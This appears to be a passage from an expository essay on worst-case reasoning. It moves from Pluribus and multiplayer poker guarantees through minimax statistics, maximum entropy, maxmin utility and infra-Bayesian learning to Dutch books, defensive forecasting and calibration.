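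Pluribus therefore lets every player in the search, including itself, choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. The search then rates an unbalanced strategy lower, because an opponent can choose the continuation that does best against it. Brown and Sandholm think this method cuts the computing and memory required by a factor of at least 100,000. Pluribus ran on only two processors during play and took about 20 seconds per hand against copies of itself.

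Pluribus's search is a form of unsafe subgame solving, which Brown and Sandholm acknowledge is not theoretically sound and can sometimes do very badly. To reduce the risk, Pluribus always searches from the start of the current betting round, in case opponents changed their strategies earlier in the round.

They tested Pluribus in two experiments:

| | Five professionals, one Pluribus | One professional, five copies of Pluribus |
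|---|---|---|
| Hands | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pluribus's average winnings (mbb/g) | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Standard error (mbb/g) | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| One-tailed p-value | 0.028 | 0.014 |

The first experiment ran for 12 days with a pool of 13 professionals, including all four who had lost to Libratus. Each had won at least $1 million at poker. They played under fixed aliases, so they could study each other's habits without knowing each other's identities, and they earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depending on their results. In the second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands. Elias lost 40 mbb/g (standard error 22) and Ferguson lost 25 mbb/g (standard error 20).

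These figures come from a method that cuts the variance by a factor of about nine, so 10,000 hands give roughly as much information as 90,000 would without it. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the first experiment runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/g. The result was statistically significant only because Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was ahead. A two-sided test would have fallen just short. The two experiments are more convincing together, since evenly matched players would produce two results this good less than 1% of the time.

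The first is the better test of the problem in the heads-or-tails game, because Pluribus was alone among five people who hadn't learned to play from it. But it didn't test the worst case, because the organisers asked the professionals not to collude, as the rules of poker require. Two players who secretly cooperated might have done much better. Brown and Sandholm write that their techniques "do not have known strong theoretical guarantees on performance" outside two-player zero-sum games.

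### Why did it win anyway?

Self-play does not always work as well in multiplayer games as it did for Pluribus. In the board game Diplomacy, a program called DORA learned by self-play and did well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like opponents. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, suggest that poker is easier for self-play because it is close to a sum of two-player games.

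Suppose each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from separate zero-sum games against each opponent. No-regret self-play then leads to a Nash equilibrium, as it does with two players.

The heads-or-tails game can't be split into pairwise payments like this, because what a player wins depends on whether the other two agree with each other. Suppose a player picks heads in two rounds. If the game could be split up, the player would get the same total from facing two heads and then two tails as from facing one of each twice, with the opponents swapping choices in between, because each opponent picks heads once and tails once in both cases. But the first total is 0 − 2 = −2 and the second is 1 + 1 = 2.

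Being a sum of two-player games isn't enough for safety, though. MacQueen and Wright give an example in which two players can attack either each other or a third player, who can relax or defend. If the first two attack each other, the third can safely relax. If only one of them switches to attacking the third player, they gain nothing, because they lose to the other attacker what they win from the third player. If both switch, the third player loses to both.

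They therefore add a condition that at any approximate equilibrium of the whole game, no player could gain more than γ in any of the two-player games taken separately. Let δ be the largest difference between the real payoffs and those of the sum. With n players, a strategy learned by no-regret self-play then earns at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ

less against new opponents than it did against its training partners, if everyone plays independently.

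MacQueen and Wright tested this on three-player Leduc hold'em, using strategies that CFR+ had learned from different random starting points. Among these strategies, γ averaged 0.004 and δ averaged 0.009, which gives a bound of about 0.026 units per game. On average, the largest actual losses were about two-fifths of the bound. CFR+ also came within 0.013 of an equilibrium every time, whereas a 2010 study found a gap of 0.130 with CFR. Both γ and δ were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which self-taught players develop incompatible conventions.

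They conjecture that good players of full hold'em also stay in a part of the game where γ and δ are small, but the game is too large to check whether this is true. The conjecture seems plausible, since many hands come down to two players after the others fold. The 2011 winner of the three-player computer competition used separate strategies for common situations in which one player had folded early. However, the Leduc figures cover only opponents who trained in the same way, so they don't show how much an unusual or hostile opponent could win.

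### Substitutes for the guarantee

Ge and colleagues propose the more modest standard that a player in a symmetric game should win at least an equal share of the total payoff. In the heads-or-tails game, an equal share is 0. They prove that no method can guarantee this in every symmetric game unless all the opponents use the same strategy and don't change it too quickly. Even then, the player must learn how the opponents play, because no fixed strategy is always enough. For example, flipping a coin wins less than an equal share against two opponents who both pick heads.

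The first condition is less restrictive than it sounds. If a site seats players at random from a large pool, facing a few of them is almost the same as facing copies of the pool's average strategy. When payoffs range from −1 to 1, the difference is at most 2(n − 2)²/N for a table of n players and a pool of N. For six-player tables and a pool of 10,000, this bound is 0.0032.

If the opponents' shared strategy is fixed, a no-regret learner secures an equal share in the long run. A player who copied that strategy would average an equal share by symmetry, so the best fixed action earns at least as much. If the opponents change at a moderate rate, repeating what one of them did in the previous round can be better.

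In one experiment, Ge and colleagues had two opponents pick the first of two options 49% of the time. A no-regret learner always settled on the second option and won about 0.01 per round at the experiment's stakes. Several forms of self-play, including the basic method behind Pluribus's blueprint, settled on the losing option in 42–52% of runs. The test was deliberately awkward and left out Pluribus's search. A hostile opponent could still exploit every strategy tested, including the no-regret learner's. Aiming for an equal share also requires modelling opponents, which two-player programs had managed without.

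Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, offer a check for programs that search during play. They measure how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium by the most that any one player could gain by switching alone, and prove a limit on how much a new search result can increase this gap. The calculation has to include every opponent. In one of their examples, a program's change of strategy lowers one opponent's payoff by 1 and raises another's by 1. The first opponent now has a reason to switch, but the only sign of this in the calculation is the second opponent's higher payoff.

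They tested the check on three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker, counting an update as harmful if it increased the gap by more than 0.02 antes. A standard search method produced harmful updates 29% of the time in Kuhn and 2% in Leduc. The check rejected all of them and accepted 41% of all updates in Kuhn and 86% in Leduc. The check doesn't yet cover searches that stop before the end of the hand, as Pluribus's do.

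Even a gap of zero wouldn't restore the two-player guarantee. Three players who choose by flipping coins have a gap of zero, but any one of them still loses 1 per round if the other two start picking heads.

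## Can a belief be chosen by assuming the worst about the world?

The poker guarantee depends on a single opponent with exactly opposite interests. A reasoner facing an uncertain world has no such opponent but can act as if there were one. In this imaginary game, nature picks a probability distribution from a permitted set. The reasoner picks a forecast or decision without seeing nature's choice, and a loss function scores the result. The reasoner tries to make the worst case as good as possible, as an equilibrium poker player does.

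### Statistics as a zero-sum game

Abraham Wald connected statistics with von Neumann's game theory in 1945. His book *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) includes the example of a buyer who must accept or reject a batch of goods after inspecting only part of it. In the game, Nature chooses how many units are defective, and the buyer chooses a rule for what to do after each possible inspection result.

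Suppose a batch has either no defective units or half defective units, and the buyer can inspect only one. Rejecting a good batch costs 1 and accepting a bad one costs 2. If the inspected unit is defective, the batch must be bad, so the buyer rejects the batch. If the unit works, the buyer accepts the batch with probability a. The expected loss is 1 − a for a good batch. For a bad batch it is a, because the inspection misses the problem half the time and accepting the batch then costs 2. The larger of these losses is smallest at a = 1/2, where both are 1/2. Always accepting or always rejecting after seeing a working unit would raise the worst-case expected loss to 1. The caller in the bluffing game has to randomise for the same reason.

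Von Neumann's theorem covered games with finitely many pure strategies, but a statistician usually has to consider infinitely many distributions. Wald extended the theory to such games, and in 1949 he showed that minimax solutions, those with the smallest worst-case loss, exist under fairly weak conditions.

### A die with an average of 4.5

The physicist E. T. Jaynes invented a puzzle about a loaded die to illustrate the principle of maximum entropy (van Enk 2014, *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*). A fair die averages 3.5 spots, but this one averages 4.5. What probability should a forecaster who knows only that average give to each face?

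Many dice would fit. One might show only 4s and 5s, and another only 3s and 6s. Jaynes's principle is to choose the distribution P with the highest entropy,

H(P) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. Philosophers and statisticians have long disputed why anyone should maximise it. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) explain maximising entropy as the solution to a game against nature.

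Suppose the forecaster announces a distribution q, and the outcome x then costs −ln q(x), called the logarithmic loss. A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of 1 loses nothing, and one who gave it 1/6 loses 1.79 (the unit is the nat). Let Γ be the set of distributions nature may choose from. If Γ is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members, then under very general conditions

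max over P in Γ of (min over q of E_P[−ln q(x)]) = min over q of (max over P in Γ of E_P[−ln q(x)])

where E_P is the average when P is the true distribution. On the left, the forecaster knows P. The best forecast is then P itself, with an expected loss of H(P), so the left side is the highest entropy in the set. On the right, the forecaster has to commit first. The theorem also says that the best forecast on the right is the maximum-entropy distribution, and that no other forecast does as well. Grünwald and Dawid credit the mathematician Flemming Topsøe with this result, from 1979.

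If the set of possibilities isn't convex, the safest forecast can lie outside it. Suppose a coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, with nothing in between. Both possibilities have an entropy of 0.33, but a forecaster who picks the wrong one has an average log loss of 2.08. The safest forecast is 50%, which isn't in the set but limits the average loss to 0.69.

For the die, a forecaster can start by looking for a forecast whose expected loss doesn't depend on which of the permitted dice is real. This happens if every extra spot changes the loss by the same amount, because the expected loss then depends only on the average number of spots. Each face must therefore be some fixed multiple r as likely as the face before it, which gives

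p(k) = rᵏ / (r + r² + ... + r⁶)

With an average of 4.5 spots, the expected loss is ln(r + r² + ... + r⁶) − 4.5 ln r. The loss is 1.79 at r = 1, the forecast for a fair die, and 1.72 at r = 2. The minimum is 1.61, at r ≈ 1.449, where the forecast's own average is also 4.5.

| Face | Probability | Loss if it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 2.91 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 2.54 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 1.80 |
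| 5 | 0.240 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 1.06 |

If the die shows only 4s and 5s, equally often, the expected loss is (1.80 + 1.43)/2 ≈ 1.61. If it shows only 3s and 6s, equally often, the loss is (2.17 + 1.06)/2 ≈ 1.61. If it shows a 1 three times in ten and a 6 otherwise, the loss is also about 1.61.

Any other forecast has a worse worst case, because it would lose more than 1.61 on average if the die had exactly the probabilities in the table. For example, a forecast of 0.5 for a 6 and 0.1 for each other face also averages 4.5 spots. It loses just 1.18 on average if the die lands only on 1 and 6, but 2.30 if it lands only on 4 and 5.

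The equilibrium bettor in the bluffing game earns 0.75 against every caller, including those it could exploit for more. The maximum-entropy forecaster gives up a similar gain. If the die showed only 4s and 5s, a forecaster who knew this could reduce the loss to 0.69, but the maximum-entropy forecaster would still lose 1.61.

### Acting on a set of probabilities

The maximum-entropy forecaster starts with a set of distributions and picks one. Economists have also studied people who keep the whole set and judge each option by its worst case. The standard motivation is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, describe two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A has 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B has red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on a draw from A than from B,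 both when betting on red and when betting on black.

No single probability can explain both choices. The first implies that red has a chance below 1/2 in urn B, and the second implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 1. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) explain in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that choices like these conflict with the usual assumption that people's uncertainty takes the form of probabilities.

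In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which preferences fit the following rule. A person has a closed, convex set C of distributions and a utility function u, and values an option f at

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

If the chance of red in urn B could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour that pays $100 if it wins has a worst-case expected value of $40 (taking utility to be money). The same bet on urn A is worth $50.

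This rule, called maxmin expected utility, requires two axioms besides standard conditions such as transitivity. Uncertainty aversion means that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50, more than a bet on either colour alone. Certainty-independence means that mixing the same guaranteed payoff into two options doesn't change which of them is better.

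### Infra-Bayesianism

Worst-case reasoning over sets could also help with realizability, the assumption that one of the reasoner's hypotheses is true. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a Bayesian reasoner can predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis even if all its hypotheses are false, but that the known guarantees for good actions require a true one. This requirement is hard to meet when the world contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. The strategy that learns well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, so at least one of the players may have no true hypothesis about the other.

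Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the objects it moves, but not of the people around it, who may react to what it has done before. A hypothesis can therefore assign a convex set of distributions to each action. The hypothesis is true as long as what happens always stays within those sets, even if nothing else about the people's behaviour is predictable.

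In each round, the learner chooses an action, and an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action. The learner then sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a reward. Let V* be the highest expected reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. Regret over T rounds is

R_T = T × V* − expected total reward

For instance, suppose the true hypothesis specifies only that action A yields 1 unit of reward with a probability between 40% and 90%, and action B with a probability between 50% and 60%. B guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 per round, while A guarantees only 0.4, so V* = 0.5. Low regret therefore requires an average of nearly 0.5 per round, even if A would have yielded more. Appel and Kosoy don't use external regret because, in some problems with many steps, it unavoidably grows exponentially with the number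 of steps. Kosoy (2024) explains in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that their benchmark is the value of a zero-sum game.

Kosoy's thesis gave an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T for a family of problems with linear structure. Appel and Kosoy reduced the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear. For tasks that move through a finite set of states, they also reduced the growth in regret from about T^(2/3) to √T. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on average regret shrinks by a factor of 10 at the new rate, compared with 4.6 at the old one. However, their algorithm could take an impractical amount of computation.

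Kosoy and Pathak found a special case that a computer can handle efficiently, also with regret of about √T. Each hypothesis in this case is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. In a simpler version of their method, with regret of about T^(2/3), the learner starts out optimistic about what the adversary can do, considering only a small range of outcomes possible. It picks the action with the best worst case within that range, repeats it for a block of rounds, and averages the results. It expands the range only if the average falls outside it.

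This learner may never identify the true hypothesis. If the adversary never uses some of its options, the learner won't find out about them, but it loses nothing as a result. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors in this setting. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm exists for them.

Infra-Bayesian agents have had little practical testing. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present what they call the first proof-of-concept agent. It had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents, but only on small problems in which the agent's situation never changes.

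### Nature isn't hostile

Planning for the worst can raise the average loss if the worst is rare. In the inspection example, suppose only one batch in ten is bad. A buyer who accepts whenever the inspected unit works loses 0.1 per batch on average, while the minimax buyer loses 0.5. Wald conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the loss, but thought it was not unreasonable to act as if it did, since the experimenter doesn't know nature's choice.

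A better reply is that the buyer can put what they know into the permitted set. If they know that at most a fifth of batches are bad, the minimax rule is to accept whenever the unit works, and the worst-case loss falls from 0.5 to 0.2. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) adds that minimax decisions often match those of a Bayesian with a maximum-entropy prior, which few people would call overly pessimistic.

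An infra-Bayesian learner can also benefit when the environment is favourable. Suppose its hypotheses include the hypothesis that A pays exactly 90% of the time. If A does, both this hypothesis and the vaguer one are true. A learner with low regret for every true hypothesis must therefore average nearly 0.9, not just 0.5. But it has this guarantee only because one of its hypotheses describes the favourable pattern, so it could fail to exploit an opponent's mistake that none of them describes.

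### Which worst case?

The answer also depends on which distributions the forecaster allows. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* presents Jaynes's puzzle with a die that averaged 4.5 spots over N tosses. If N is small, the true average could easily be different. If the forecaster allows any average from 4 to 5, the minimax forecast is the maximum-entropy distribution with an average of 4. Compared with fixing the average at 4.5, this lowers the probability of a 6 from 0.347 to 0.247 and raises the worst-case loss from 1.61 to 1.75. If the forecaster also allows a fair die, the minimax forecast is 1/6 for every face.

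A forecaster who makes the set too small loses the guarantee. Someone who assumes an average of 4.5 when the die is fair will lose 1.98 on average, more than the 1.79 from giving every face the same probability. The set therefore has to contain the true distribution. This is still a realizability assumption, but a weaker one than requiring a single distribution to be exactly right. Grünwald and Halpern reply that definite boundaries are sometimes natural, for example when the rules of a game make an event impossible. That doesn't settle where the boundaries should be for a die with a few recorded tosses.

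Changing the loss function can also change the answer. Suppose the forecaster names a face and loses 1 if it is wrong. If the die's average must be 4.5, nature's best choice is a die that shows 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally often, because any other permitted die has a face that comes up more than a quarter of the time. The forecaster can be right at least a quarter of the time, whatever permitted die nature chooses, by naming 3, 4, 5 and 6 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Nature's worst-case die never shows a 1 or a 2, but the maximum-entropy forecast gives them a combined probability of 13%.

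Grünwald and Dawid handle this by defining a different entropy for each loss function. Their theorem then covers many kinds of decision, and logarithmic loss remains the natural choice for data compression and some kinds of betting. This dependence on the loss function makes sense if a forecast is a tool for a particular decision, but it is harder to accept if a belief is supposed to describe the world, since the dice are the same in both games. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether people should reason this way.

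### Plans that change after new evidence

Someone who minimises the worst case can make a plan while knowing they will later abandon it. In Grünwald and Halpern's example, an agent must predict whether Y will be 0 or 1. She knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3, and that she will first see a signal, X, which is also 0 or 1. She knows nothing about how X relates to Y.

Before seeing the signal, her best plan is to ignore it and always predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. Suppose she then sees X = 0. X might always equal Y, which would make Y 0, or always differ from Y, which would make Y 1. If she updates every distribution in her set by Bayes' rule, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. Her best worst-case choice is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. The same happens if she sees X = 1, so seeing the signal makes her predictions worse whatever its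 value.

Grünwald and Halpern explain this as a switch between two games against a bookie. In the first game, the bookie chooses the distribution before anyone sees the signal, and must choose one in which Y is 1 two-thirds of the time. In the second, the bookie chooses after seeing the signal and can make the agent's prediction wrong whichever signal appears. No single permitted distribution could do that for both signals. Each game has a consistent solution, but the agent goes wrong by planning for the first game and then playing the second.

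The two games have compatible solutions if the set of distributions is "rectangular", meaning it includes every combination of a permitted probability for the signal and a permitted distribution of Y after each signal. But making the set in this example rectangular adds every possible distribution, so the agent has to give up her knowledge that Y is usually 1. She then tosses a coin from the start, which is consistent but worse than her original plan. The economist Klaus Nehring instead accepts some inconsistency and argues that robust choice can legitimately break the usual consistency conditions.

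Infra-Bayesianism changes the update rule. As Aryal and colleagues describe it, the agent keeps a record of what its plan would have earned in the cases that the evidence has ruled out. Suppose the agent earns 1 for a correct prediction, planned to predict 1 after either signal, and now sees X = 0. It scores each option by adding what that option earns when X = 0 to what the plan would have earned when X = 1, using the worst distribution in its original set. Predicting 1 scores 2/3. Tossing a coin scores 1/3, because Y might be 1 exactly when X is 0. The agent therefore keeps to its plan. The alternative payoffs in Libratus's subgame solving have a similar purpose.

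### Evidence that widens uncertainty

Updating every distribution in a set can also make a reasoner less certain, whatever the evidence shows. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in 1993. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) illustrates it with two coins. Suppose the first coin is fair and the second lands heads with an unknown probability b. The chance that they match is b/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2, whatever b is. Once the first coin has landed, the chance of a match becomes b if it shows heads or 1 − b if it shows tails, and either could be anything from 0 to 1.

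A trader could profit from this. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the coins match. Before the tosses, a reasoner who values the ticket by its worst case considers it worth $0.50 and will pay $0.49 for it. After seeing the first coin, the reasoner values it at nothing and will sell it back for $0.01. The trader makes $0.48 without knowing anything about the second coin. So a rule meant to protect against the worst case can lead to a certain loss. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this if the reasoner planned to keep the ticket after either result. The worst-case value of selling after heads is then half a cent, while that of keeping the ticket is $0.50.

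Dilation isn't always a sign of bad reasoning. In the coin example, the first toss exposed the reasoner's ignorance about the other coin, which the fair coin had hidden. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) shows that medical tests can have the same effect when they may or may not be informative. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and a test is right between 50% and 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people. After a positive result, the chance of disease is between 10% and 50%. After a negative one, it is between about 1% and 10%. Both ranges are less precise than the original figure, but a doctor would still want to know which one applied.

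## Can a forecaster stop every bettor from profiting?

Worst-case forecasting still needs a set of possibilities that includes the truth. A forecaster can drop that requirement by aiming only to stop bettors from profiting. How much this achieves depends on which bettors the forecaster faces.

### Dutch books

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain a probability of 50%, and will buy or sell tickets priced to match. A bettor sells the forecaster a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for $0.60, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't for $0.50. The bettor collects $1.10 and has to pay $1 on exactly one of the tickets, so he keeps $0.10 whatever the weather. If the two probabilities added up to less than 100%, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

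A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this idea to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. Beliefs that obey these laws are called "coherent", and a forecaster who has them can't be caught in a Dutch book. The price of each ticket equals its average payout under the forecaster's own probabilities. Any combination of bets therefore has an average gain of zero under those probabilities, so it can't make the bettor money in every case.

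Coherence is a weak defence. Suppose a forecaster in a desert announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning. These probabilities are coherent, but a bettor who sells the forecaster a rain ticket every day makes $0.90 on each dry day. This isn't a Dutch book, because the bettor would have lost money if it had rained. The forecaster who gave every toss of the alternating coin a 50% chance of heads was also coherent and still lost money.

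### The forecasting game

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, treat forecasting as a game played over many rounds. In each round, the forecaster names a probability p for some event, and the bettor chooses a stake s. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor gains

s(y − p)

A bettor with a positive stake s buys s tickets at price p, and a bettor with a negative stake sells |s| tickets at that price. For example, a bettor with a stake of 2 at p = 0.3 gains 1.40 if the event happens and loses 0.60 if it doesn't.

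The bettor starts with $1 and can never risk more money than they have. Their wealth then measures how badly the forecasts fit the outcomes. If each p is the true chance of the event given everything that has happened so far, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Conversely, the mathematician Jean Ville proved that if the forecaster's probabilities give some pattern of outcomes less than a 5% chance, there is a betting strategy that ends up with more than $20 whenever that pattern occurs. Betting strategies can therefore serve as statistical tests of the forecasts.

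Now suppose the forecaster knows how the bettor will respond to each possible forecast. The bettor announces a stake s(p) for every p, the forecaster picks p, and the outcome follows. If s is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the forecaster can always prevent a gain:

- If s(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster announces that p, and the bettor stakes nothing.
- If s is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces p = 1. The bettor pays $1 for tickets that never pay more than $1.
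- If s is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces p = 0. The bettor gives away tickets that might pay $1.

There are no other cases, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. The proof makes no assumption about what causes the outcomes, so even an enemy who chose each outcome after seeing the forecast couldn't help the bettor gain.

Suppose a bettor thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, and the forecaster's announced probability, p, sets the price of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The bettor stakes 0.7 − p, buying tickets when p is below 0.7 and selling them when it is above. The forecaster can prevent a profit by announcing 70%, which reduces the stake to zero. If the bettor is well informed, this defence makes the forecaster's probabilities well informed too.

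The same method works against several bettors at once. Suppose 20 of them start with $0.05 each. Their combined stake is continuous if their separate stakes are, so the forecaster can keep their total wealth from rising above $1. No bettor's wealth can fall below zero, so none can have more than $1, or 20 times their starting wealth.

### Calibration

The forecasts depend on which bettors the forecaster defends against. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) begins with the simple goal of making the average forecast match the proportion of events that happen. The forecaster can start with 0, then announce 1 whenever the total of the outcomes so far exceeds the total of the forecasts, and 0 otherwise, which amounts to repeating the last outcome. After T rounds, the average forecast is within 1/T of the proportion of events that happened.

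On the alternating coin, however, this forecaster is certain and wrong on every toss after the first. Its errors cancel out because the average forecast and the proportion of heads are both close to 50%.

Calibration is a stricter standard, under which events given a probability of about 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A forecaster can achieve it by defending against bettors who each bet only on forecasts in one range. Suppose there are ten ranges, with two bettors for each. One bets that events will happen more often than forecast, and the other that they will happen less often. Each stakes 2% of their wealth when a forecast falls in their range, and less near the edges so that the stake changes continuously with the forecast.

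If events in a range kept happening more than 2 percentage points more often than forecast, the first bettor's wealth would grow exponentially. But none of the 20 bettors can multiply their money by more than 20. An inequality from Vovk and colleagues turns this into a limit on the gap between the average forecast in a range and the proportion of those events that happen:

gap ≤ ln 20 / (0.02N) + 0.02

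N is the number of forecasts in the range, with those near the edges counting as fractions. After 10,000 such forecasts, the gap is at most 3.5 percentage points.

A calibrated forecaster can still miss obvious patterns. For example, a forecaster who always gives the alternating coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated. So a forecaster must also defend against bettors who use other information, such as the previous toss.

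Perdomo and Recht present a general method for this. The designer chooses a list of features Φ(x, p), which are numbers that can depend on the available information x and, without jumps, on the forecast p. Before each round, the forecaster calculates

S(p) = Σ [Φ(x, p) · Φ(x_i, p_i)] (y_i − p_i)

The sum runs over past rounds, and the dot product multiplies matching features and adds the results. S(p) is the total of past errors, each weighted by how much its round resembles the current one. The forecaster announces 1 if S(1) is at least zero, or 0 if S(0) is at most zero. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and the forecaster announces a root in between, which a computer can find by repeatedly halving the interval.

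Let M be the largest possible length of the feature list, treated as a vector. After T rounds, the average error on any feature is at most M/√T. The proof works like the one for regret matching, because each forecast ensures that the new errors never point in the same direction as the accumulated ones.

For the alternating coin, it is enough to use one feature that marks tosses following heads and another that marks tosses following tails. The forecaster keeps a separate total of errors for each. The first time a toss follows heads, the total is zero, so the forecaster predicts heads and is wrong. The total becomes −1, and from then on the forecaster correctly predicts tails after heads. After tails, it predicts heads and is always right.

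The forecaster learns this pattern without assuming that the coin will keep following it, but only because someone included the right features. If the coin instead repeats heads, heads, tails, tails, the previous toss alone doesn't help predict the next one, and a bettor who remembers two tosses could still win.

A forecaster using features that depend only on the forecast can still track some changes. Vovk and colleagues tested one on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost identical to a standard estimate based on the proportion of ones so far. They dropped fairly quickly after the zeros began, and rose when the ones began but paused around 50%.

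### A stake with a jump

The forecaster's defence can fail if the bettor's stake isn't a continuous function of the forecast, p. Suppose the bettor stakes +1 when p is below 0.5 and −1 when p is 0.5 or more. The stake is never zero, and it isn't positive everywhere or negative everywhere. If the event happens exactly when p is below 0.5, the bettor gains at least 0.5 in every round, because the gain is 1 − p when p is below 0.5 and p otherwise.

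In 1985 the statistician Philip Dawid showed that no method that always announces a definite probability can be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. For any such method, he used a sequence in which events given less than a 50% chance always happen and all other events never do. David Oakes published a related impossibility result the same year.

This is consistent with the result for continuous stakes. If a forecaster who defends against continuous bettors faces Dawid's rule, the forecasts approach 0.5, with some slightly below it and others equal to it or slightly above. Vovk and colleagues point out that someone who can read the forecasts only to a limited precision can't detect the miscalibration. To profit, the bettor has to distinguish forecasts just below 0.5 from 0.5 itself, however close they are.

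The forecaster can also solve the problem by randomising. Suppose the forecaster announces 0.49 or 0.50 with equal probability, and the outcome can't depend on which number is chosen.

| | Bettor's gain at 0.49 | Bettor's gain at 0.50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event happens** | 0.51 | −0.50 | 0.005 |
| **Event doesn't happen** | −0.49 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

The bettor's average gain falls from at least 0.5 to 0.005, and choosing two probabilities closer together reduces it further.

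This method works for any stake function with values between −1 and 1, however many jumps it has. The forecaster uses only a grid of probabilities from 0 to 1, spaced δ apart. If the stake at 0 isn't positive, or the stake at 1 isn't negative, the forecaster announces that end point and the bettor can't gain. Otherwise, the stake is positive at some probability on the grid and zero or negative at the next. The forecaster randomises between these two so that the average stake is zero. The bettor's average gain is then the same for either outcome, and at most δ/2.

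As in poker, the other side may know the probabilities the forecaster uses to randomise, but not the result of the draw. Someone who could see the announced forecast before deciding the outcome could still defeat the forecaster by using Dawid's rule.

### The calibration theorem

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be almost perfectly calibrated on every sequence of outcomes, as long as each outcome doesn't depend on the forecaster's random draw for that round. Perdomo and Recht credit them with starting an influential line of work on forecasting as a game.

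The theorem has a short proof based on von Neumann's minimax theorem. Suppose there are T rounds and the forecaster can announce only the probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. For each forecast, take the gap between the announced probability and the proportion of events that happened when the forecaster announced it. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by how often the forecaster used each forecast. The forecaster tries to minimise this error, and a second player, nature, chooses the outcomes to maximise it. This is a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies.

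First suppose nature must announce a mixed strategy before the game. The forecaster can then calculate the true chance of each event, given what has happened so far, and round it to the nearest allowed forecast. Rounding adds at most 0.05 to the error. The rest of the error comes from chance and, with 11 possible forecasts, averages at most √(11/T)/2 over T rounds. For 10,000 rounds that is at most 0.017, so the expected error is at most 0.067.

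The minimax theorem implies that it doesn't matter whether the forecaster or the opponent commits to a strategy first. So the forecaster has a mixed strategy that guarantees an expected error of at most 0.067 however the outcomes are chosen, even if the person choosing them knows the strategy. The proof doesn't show how to construct this strategy, but the methods above are practical alternatives.

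A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence of expertise, because someone who knows nothing about the weather could achieve one by carefully tracking past errors.

### When the bettor knows more mathematics

A reasoner can also be uncertain about facts that aren't random. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, logic and arithmetic already imply it, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating the digit.

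Coherence therefore requires knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs, which no real reasoner does. A bookie can make a Dutch book against any real reasoner by working out a consequence that the reasoner hasn't. The continuous-stake method doesn't solve this problem by itself, because it protects the forecaster only against a chosen set of bettors, and there is no limit to the mathematics a bettor might know.

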